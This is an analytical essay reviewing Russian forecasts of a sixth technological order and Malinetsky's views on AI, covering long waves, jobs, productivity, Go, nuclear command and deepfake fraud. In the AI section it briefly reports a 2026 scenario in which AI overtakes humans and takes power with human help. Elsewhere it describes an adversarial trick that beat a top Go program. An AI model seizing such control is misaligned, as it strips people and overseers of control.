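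Nanotechnology was the most prominent technology in the early forecasts. Glazyev and Kharitonov (2009) called it the key factor of the new order in the title of a book they edited, *Нанотехнологии как ключевой фактор нового технологического уклада в экономике*. Russia had founded a state corporation for it, Rusnano, two years earlier, and Malinetsky now asks what became of its great prospects. Glazyev and Kosakyan list nanotechnology last and include in it any processor with features smaller than 100 nanometres, which covers practically every advanced chip since the early 2000s. Nanotechnology became important, but mostly inside the chip industry that had led the fifth order.

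### Russia's position and chances

Malinetsky has written on this subject since at least his preprint *Designing of Future and Modernization of Russia* (2010), which grew out of a Keldysh Institute project on modelling world development. In a 2019 article he described a widening gap between countries that can make mobile phones and countries that can only use them. In 2024 he put Russia's share of the world high-technology market at 0.3 per cent and wrote that Taiwan makes chips at the 3-nanometre level while Russia makes them at 90. The leading manufacturers reached the 90-nanometre level about twenty years earlier.

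Malinetsky blames this on the loss of Russia's applied research institutes, which linked fundamental research to finished products. He estimates that for every rouble spent on fundamental research, applied research costs ten and developing a finished product costs a hundred. Applied institutes produce about three quarters of inventions, but Russia closed most of its institutes in the 1990s. Malinetsky compares the result to a car without an engine or wheels, which will not move however much petrol the government adds. He therefore doubts that doubling research spending to 2 per cent of national output by 2030, as Putin has proposed, will be enough. He cites the nuclear industry, which kept its applied institutes and has done well. Russia is indeed the world's leading exporter of reactors, but this is only one case, and the industry also kept its state backing.

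Malinetsky writes that in thirty years Russia's output grew by 30 per cent while China's grew 35-fold. This comparison is misleading because it appears to mix two measures. The Chinese figure is close to growth in current dollars, and the Russian one looks like growth after inflation. China's growth far exceeded Russia's on either measure, but in current dollars Russia's output more than quadrupled between 1993 and 2023, and after inflation China's rose about twelvefold.

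Malinetsky nevertheless thinks the situation can change with thirty years of hard work and full state support. He cites Mstislav Keldysh, the mathematician who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who believed a country should have one or two strategic priorities. For Russia, he proposes biotechnology and medicine as one priority and a domestic computing and telecommunications industry as the other.

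Glazyev gives a more specific reason for hope. When one order replaces another, the leading countries have factories and skills that are losing value, while a latecomer can invest directly in the new industries. He cites Russia and the United States in the late nineteenth century and Japan after the Second World War as examples. The opportunity is brief because entry becomes more expensive. Glazyev put the cost of a chip factory at $50 million in 1992 and $250 million in 2010. These figures are far too low for the most advanced plants, which already cost several billion dollars in 2010, but he is right that costs rose. The rising cost now puts Russia at a disadvantage, at least in chips.

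Glazyev and Kosakyan try to measure how far Russia is behind other countries. For each product, they take Russian sales in 2023 and find the year in which another country's sales reached the same level. By this measure, Russia is more than fifteen years behind the United States in most of the technologies they list. Much of this gap reflects the size of the American market, so they repeat the comparison per person. The results for the United States are similar, but the gap with China is much smaller. Their figures include imports, so they measure what Russians buy, which may differ greatly from what Russia can make.

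Some of the results cannot be right. One puts Russia more than fifteen years behind the United States in generative AI. Americans would then have been spending as much on it before 2008 as Russians did in 2023, but there was practically no such market at the time. The figure presumably comes from extrapolating a fitted growth curve backwards.

### An order or an era

Malinetsky treats the humanitarian-technological revolution as larger than the start of the sixth order. In 2019 he used Bell's phases to tie it to the end of the industrial era and of capitalism. In the 2024 article he connects the sixth order with biotechnology, and attributes the great role of humanitarian technologies to the post-industrial phase of civilisation. Other writers do not distinguish the revolution from the sixth order. Zolotareva, Darda and Tikhomirova (2021), for example, put the revolution in the title of an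 article about readiness for a new technological order.

The natural way to combine the two timescales is to make the sixth order the first of the post-industrial phase. But Malinetsky's industrial phase begins only with the twentieth century, too late to include the cotton mills and railways of the first two orders. If it started around 1770, it would contain all five completed orders.

If orders have replaced one another four times without ending the industrial phase, the arrival of a sixth does not by itself show that the phase is ending now. Aseeva, much like Malinetsky, sets the sixth order apart by arguing that it changes human nature, whereas the first five transformed the nature around us. Yet vaccination dates from the first order and the contraceptive pill from the fourth, and both profoundly changed human bodies and lives. Editing genes that children inherit would be a clearer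 break, but it is not yet an industry.

### The Grinins' cybernetic revolution

Leonid Grinin, a historian and philosopher, and Anton Grinin, a biologist, have a rival scheme that handles the timescales more neatly. They recognise three great revolutions in production: the agrarian, the industrial and the cybernetic. They date the last from the 1950s to about the 2070s, so it spans several Kondratiev waves. They expect its final phase, starting in the 2030s, to be the age of self-regulating systems, which need little human intervention. An early example is an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor. The sensor takes a reading every few minutes, and the pump adjusts the dose even while the patient sleeps.

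The Grinins expect medicine to lead this phase because populations are ageing and people will pay a great deal for health. They place it at the centre of a group that also includes additive manufacturing (3D printing), nano- and biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive technologies. *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging* criticises the inventor Raymond Kurzweil's belief that ever-faster progress will soon make people immortal. Glazyev and Kosakyan accept the conclusion about medicine but complain that the Grinins do not show in detail how the technologies depend on one another.

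Malinetsky and the Grinins therefore agree about medicine but disagree about what makes the period new. The Grinins think it is new because machines and organisms increasingly regulate themselves, while Malinetsky thinks it is new because people and their goals are becoming central. The Grinins' criterion is easier to check, since an engineer can tell whether a pump or a vehicle works without an operator. Their main date is still in the future, so the most important test of their scheme is not yet possible.

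### Do long waves exist?

All these forecasts depend partly on long waves that many economists do not believe exist. Kondratiev removed a trend from his data and then smoothed the remainder with a nine-year average. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky, a statistician at Kondratiev's own institute, showed that averaging purely random numbers can produce convincing waves. A nine-year average would tend to produce waves much shorter than Kondratiev's fifty-year ones, but removing a badly chosen trend can leave long waves in the data.

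Glazyev concedes that researchers disagree even on the chronology. Prices, output and investment change direction at different times, so the dates depend on the indicator. A group led by the mathematician Askar Akaev, for example, places both the car and the computer in the fourth wave, while Glazyev assigns them to separate orders. Glazyev replies that Kondratiev deliberately spoke of waves rather than strict cycles, so the pattern can recur without the same timing or extent each time.

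Comparing economic waves to spring floods is less helpful than it looks. We know why rivers flood in spring, can measure the water, and have hundreds of years of records, but the industrial economy has existed long enough for only about five waves. The best statistical support for the waves comes from Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel, who in 2010 found a wave of 52 to 53 years in the growth of world output since 1870. That period covers fewer than three such waves, and two world wars, the Depression and the post-war boom fall in the middle of it, so a single run of terrible decades followed by good ones can look a lot like a cycle.

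Forecasts of new technological orders depend on a fifty-year rhythm, but the idea that technologies come in linked groups, and that old industries hold back new ones, does not. *The Possibilities of the Kondratieff Long Wave Theory in Forecasting* presents the theory as a guide to the leading technologies of the near future, with a high probability that they will materialise. However, Glazyev and Kosakyan assign a product to the sixth order if its rapid growth began after about 2010, so their data cannot also confirm that the order began then. This weakness in the dating most affects advice to latecomers, which depends on acting at the right moment. In 2010 Glazyev warned that Russia was close to losing its chance to enter the new wave, but in 2024 he and Kosakyan wrote that it could still break through to the lead with the right measures.

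## Where artificial intelligence fits

Artificial intelligence is on most lists of the sixth order's technologies, but Malinetsky gives it a smaller role than many forecasters do. In papers he has co-written since 2020, he treats it as a useful assistant that becomes dangerous when people let it make their decisions. Because he thinks the next phase of history will center on people, he regards replacing them with machines as a step back towards the industrial age.

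Malinetsky's view of the danger from AI has changed. In a 2020 paper on AI as a problem of culture, he, Tatiana Akhromeeva and Sergei Posashkov adopted a view they attributed to the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark, that primitive AI in a hybrid war between nuclear powers is a greater threat than a machine that outsmarts humanity. In 2026 Ivanov and Malinetsky published a graph in which AI catches up with people, overtakes them and may end up using them as servants. They add that AI would have human help in taking power, because some people always join the winning side.

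### Reason and intuition

Malinetsky and his 2020 co-authors divide human life into rational, emotional and intuitive "spaces". Science has spent three centuries studying the rational space, and we know almost nothing about the intuitive one. In their view, AI can solve problems but is not capable of conscience, empathy or choosing goals. For example, no calculation leads to "thou shalt not kill", since killing sometimes benefits the killer.

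They have a point about goals, since a program that finds the cheapest route cannot work out from the prices whether the trip is worth making. But their description of AI as purely rational suits older programs better than current ones. A chess computer of the 1990s scored positions by rules its programmers had written and could read. Training a neural network adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until its answers improve, and nobody can simply read its reasons from those weights, as the 2020 co-authors themselves complain. This resembles what we usually call intuition in a human expert who judges well but cannot say why.

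They also appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that the mind is not a machine. In 1931 Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, some true statement cannot be proved from it. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose built an argument on this. Suppose your mathematical ability is equivalent to some machine M. Gödel's method produces a statement G that M cannot prove if M is consistent. You can see that G is true, so you can do something that M cannot, and therefore you are not M.

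The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that you can see only that G is true *if* M is consistent, and M can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, you would have to know that M never contradicts itself, and nobody knows this about anything as complicated as a human mind. The 2020 paper cites Penrose alongside Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who both reject the argument. Its reference list includes *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which Hofstadter criticises Lucas.

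In 2023 Ilya Volnov and Malinetsky wrote that a person can solve a geometrical problem that a computer cannot. Their example was Penrose's discovery of two tile shapes that cover a plane only in patterns that never repeat. No program can decide, for every possible set of tiles, whether the set covers the plane, but no person is known to have a method for this either. Computers can also help with particular tiles. In 2023 David Smith, a retired print technician, found a single shape that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and he and three colleagues used a computer in the proof.

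### Nuclear decisions

Malinetsky makes a stronger case about nuclear weapons. He and his 2020 co-authors quote an expert who expects command systems to move to "AI against AI", with machines exchanging billions of questions instead of two leaders talking on a hotline. They respond with the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's remark that incredibly fast systems make mistakes incredibly fast. They argue that once a computer error can decide the fate of the world, the end is only a matter of time.

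If the chance of a fatal error is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The same calculation applies to human commanders, so the case for keeping them depends on whether they make such errors less likely. A 1983 incident suggests they can. When a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. He had minutes to think, which he would not have had if machines had been exchanging messages at full speed.

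Superhuman programs can also have unexpected weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program with a trick that another program had discovered. He slowly encircled a group of its stones while making diversionary moves elsewhere on the board, and the program didn't respond until it was too late. A similar weakness in a command system might stay hidden until an enemy used it.

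The 2020 paper also uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that some choices cannot be made by calculation. The police hold two suspects and have no evidence except their statements. The table shows your sentence under the paper's rules if you are one of the suspects.

| | The other confesses | The other denies |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | 1 year | 5 years |
| You deny | 0 years | 3 years |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a calculation can tell you what to do, although Malinetsky and his co-authors write that none can. Denying is better whatever the other suspect does, because it gets you 0 years instead of 1 if the other confesses, and 3 instead of 5 if the other denies. But if the other suspect reasons the same way, you both serve 3 years when you could have served 1.

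The two players can even escape the dilemma by calculation if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each confesses until the other denies, and then denies in every later round. Let p be the probability of another round. If both always confess, each serves one year per round, an expected total of 1/(1 − p) years. A player who denies from the start serves nothing in the first round and three years in every later one, an expected total of 3p/(1 − p) years. Confessing is therefore better whenever p is above one third.

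They say that superpower leaders face this dilemma when they consider a disarming nuclear strike. That would be true only if striking first were better whatever the other side did. Countries keep missile submarines at sea that can survive a strike and retaliate, so that striking first is not always better.

The clearest proposal is in a 2021 article on mathematics and AI, where Akhromeeva and Malinetsky argue that countries should give up AI for high-risk strategic decisions that the military makes in real time. They want countries to start negotiating treaties as soon as possible, as governments once did for chemical and biological weapons.

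Those treaties are a mixed precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. The 1993 chemical convention does have inspectors, and they have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. But software in a command bunker would be harder to inspect than a tank of nerve agent, because it is easy to hide and to change.

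The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These commitments are close to what Malinetsky wanted, except that nobody can verify them.

### Chess and Go

Malinetsky and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chess ended when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They recall that the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik once came to the Keldysh Institute to propose a chess program, and one of them objected that the game should be left to people. They describe grandmasters' matches today as an "intellectual striptease", in which viewers see the best move on their phones and wait to see whether the player will find it.

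Many viewers do follow games this way, and cheating with hidden computers is a real problem. But far more people now play chess. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* set off a boom only months after the 2020 paper's claim that interest in chess had fallen catastrophically.

Malinetsky and colleagues also wrongly state that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading Go player Ke Jie in May 2017, was trained without human games. That version learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone and beat the earlier version by 89 games to 11. Volnov and Malinetsky correctly wrote in 2023 that AlphaZero, a later program, learned from the rules, but Ivanov and Malinetsky repeated the mistake about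 AlphaGo in 2026.

The mistake matters little, since machines soon did learn Go without human games. There is good evidence against the more important claim, that the culture of Go is finished. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo as players tried more new moves. Some players did lose heart. Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired three years later and said that AI could not be defeated.

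### Productivity and jobs

Malinetsky and colleagues also write that computers played no economic role. Malinetsky often supports this with a finding he attributes to the economist Robert Solow, that computers raised productivity only in the industry that makes them. The 2020 paper traces the finding to a 2007 study, the 2021 article to a 1987 remark, and the 2026 article to research in the 1980s. The source seems to be a 1987 book review in which Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The exception for computer makers resembles an argument the economist Robert Gordon made around 2000.

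Growth in American output per hour sped up in the mid-1990s, after Solow wrote. It rose from about 1.5 per cent a year to about 3 per cent, where it stayed until 2004, and then fell back. The graph of multifactor productivity that Ivanov and Malinetsky reprint does not show this, because it gives averages for 1990–2001 and 2001–2010, and each period combines some of the fast years with slower ones.

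Ivanov and Malinetsky now hope that AI will bring the growth they think computers did not. Firms had used computers for decades before the years of fast growth began, and if AI follows the same pattern, its effect may be slow to appear in the statistics.

On jobs, Malinetsky relies on a forecast by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee. With each retelling, the claim has become stronger and its predicted date has moved later. In 2020 Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Posashkov reported it as a prediction of what AI would technically be able to do within 10 to 15 years. By 2023 it had become a prediction of what would happen to workers, and each text since has restarted the count of years.

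| Year of text | Forecast for US workers | Deadline, counted from the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI technically able to replace 40–50% | 2030–2035 |
| 2023 | Half lose their present work | 2033–2038 |
| 2025 | Half lose their present work | 2035–2040 |
| 2026 | Half lose their present work | 2036–2041 |

Lee's book came out in 2018, so the original deadline was about 2028 to 2033. The change of wording also matters, because a firm may keep people whom a machine could replace, whether because of the cost, the law or its customers' wishes. "Losing their present work" is vague, since the typical American has been with the same employer for only about four years, and many will be doing something else by 2040 anyway.

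Malinetsky mentions a Russian recruiting program, Vera, that handles 1,600 calls a day, compared with 40 or 50 for a person, and artists who lost two thirds of their European orders to image generators. The artists' losses are probably extreme, but he is right that image generators have reduced demand for such work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that after image generators appeared, advertisements for image work on a large freelance platform fell by about 17 per cent relative to those for work that AI affected less.

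### Past tasks and future tasks

In *On the applied mathematics, artificial intelligence and computer calculations development*, Malinetsky and Smolin (2021) consider general AI achievable, provided people do not expect magic. It would be a limited system that can learn many of the tasks at hand, and it should co-operate with people and respect the norms of civilisation. Yet they conclude that neural networks, like quantum computers, can at best help with "past tasks", not the "future tasks" of post-industrial society.

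If past tasks are problems that people already know how to solve, neural networks soon went beyond them. The usual way to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, with four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications. The mathematician Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes 49. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program built on a neural network, found a previously unknown method that takes 47 when the tables hold only zeros and ones and 1 + 1 counts as 0.

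Malinetsky and Smolin could reply that faster arithmetic is a past task by definition, because future tasks concern people and society. They would then need to name a task that AI is supposed to fail at. A good candidate is predicting how people behave in an epidemic, which Akhromeeva and Malinetsky discuss in their 2021 article. They write that Muscovites kept to the Covid-19 quarantine while few people were ill but became careless as cases rose, which made the forecasts inaccurate. If AI could predict such behaviour much better than existing models, it would be helping with a future task.

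### The third nature

Malinetsky and colleagues call the biosphere the first nature and the world of technology the second. They say a "third nature", the space of information and telecommunications, is now forming, and that AI appeared when the quantity of computing turned into a new quality. They fear that life in this space makes people childish and easy to control. The psychologist Eric Berne distinguished a Child, a Parent and an Adult in every personality, and the Child assumes that someone else knows what to do.

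The evidence for growing childishness is weak. The paper notes that *Star Wars*, *Harry Potter* and similar films dominate the list of highest-grossing films, but families buy several tickets each and many adults watch drama at home. One author lectured to about 250 first-year physics students at Moscow State University and found that none had heard of the poet Omar Khayyam and only five had read *The Three Musketeers*. Without the same count from 1985, this does not show a decline.

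There is better evidence that artificial intelligence is used to control people. In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and the police arrested him a week later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that the police had used facial recognition against him and violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Malinetsky and his colleagues expect an "electronic prison" to come from Western elites and Schwab's programme, but the cameras in this case belonged to the authorities in Moscow, their own city.

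Malinetsky and his colleagues' warning about fraud is the one that events have most clearly confirmed. They report that acquaintances lost a flat after a video call in which a convincing copy of a boss asked for a small favour. A security specialist told the Russian news agency TASS that criminals have used AI-generated voices in "fake boss" scams since late 2023. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the finance director and other colleagues. Malinetsky and his colleagues say that Russian police solve only one in five computer crimes, and they expect AI to reduce that share.

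### An assistant with limited powers

Akhromeeva and Malinetsky would leave AI to handle games and routine mental work where mistakes do little harm. For anything more serious, they think people can either trust what they do not understand, which is dangerous, or treat the machine's output as "good advice" and work out the justification themselves.

Mathematicians have a third option. An AI can write its proof in Lean, a program that checks every step, so they can rely on the result without knowing how the AI found it. Medicine and government rarely have such a checker. The "good advice" rule makes sense there, but a doctor who must reconstruct the reasoning behind every result saves little time.

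In 2026 Ivanov and Malinetsky added a method from the history of marine insurance. To value a project, multiply the gain or loss in each scenario by its probability and add up the results:

S = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

They warn that managers often leave out very bad, nearly impossible scenarios, which can reverse a decision. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of earning 100 million roubles and a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 billion. It seems to be worth 99 million if managers ignore the possible loss, but its expected value is 99 − 200, a loss of 101 million. Nobody knows the probabilities for AI, so the formula is mainly a reason to study the worst cases and can't be used to decide which uses to permit.

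In the summary of their 2025 paper, Malinetsky and colleagues describe AI as an assistant with clearly defined and regulated powers. They close by proposing that Russia decide what it wants to become in 20, 30 or 50 years, abolish its standard school-leaving exam, let teachers send disruptive pupils out of class, and teach children to understand people, with the help of writers such as Plutarch. Some of these proposals may be good for schools, but none specifies what a hospital or a ministry may use AI for.

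The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of artificial intelligence, including certain kinds of social scoring, and provides for human oversight of others, such as recruitment. It does not apply to military systems, which Akhromeeva and Malinetsky most want to limit.
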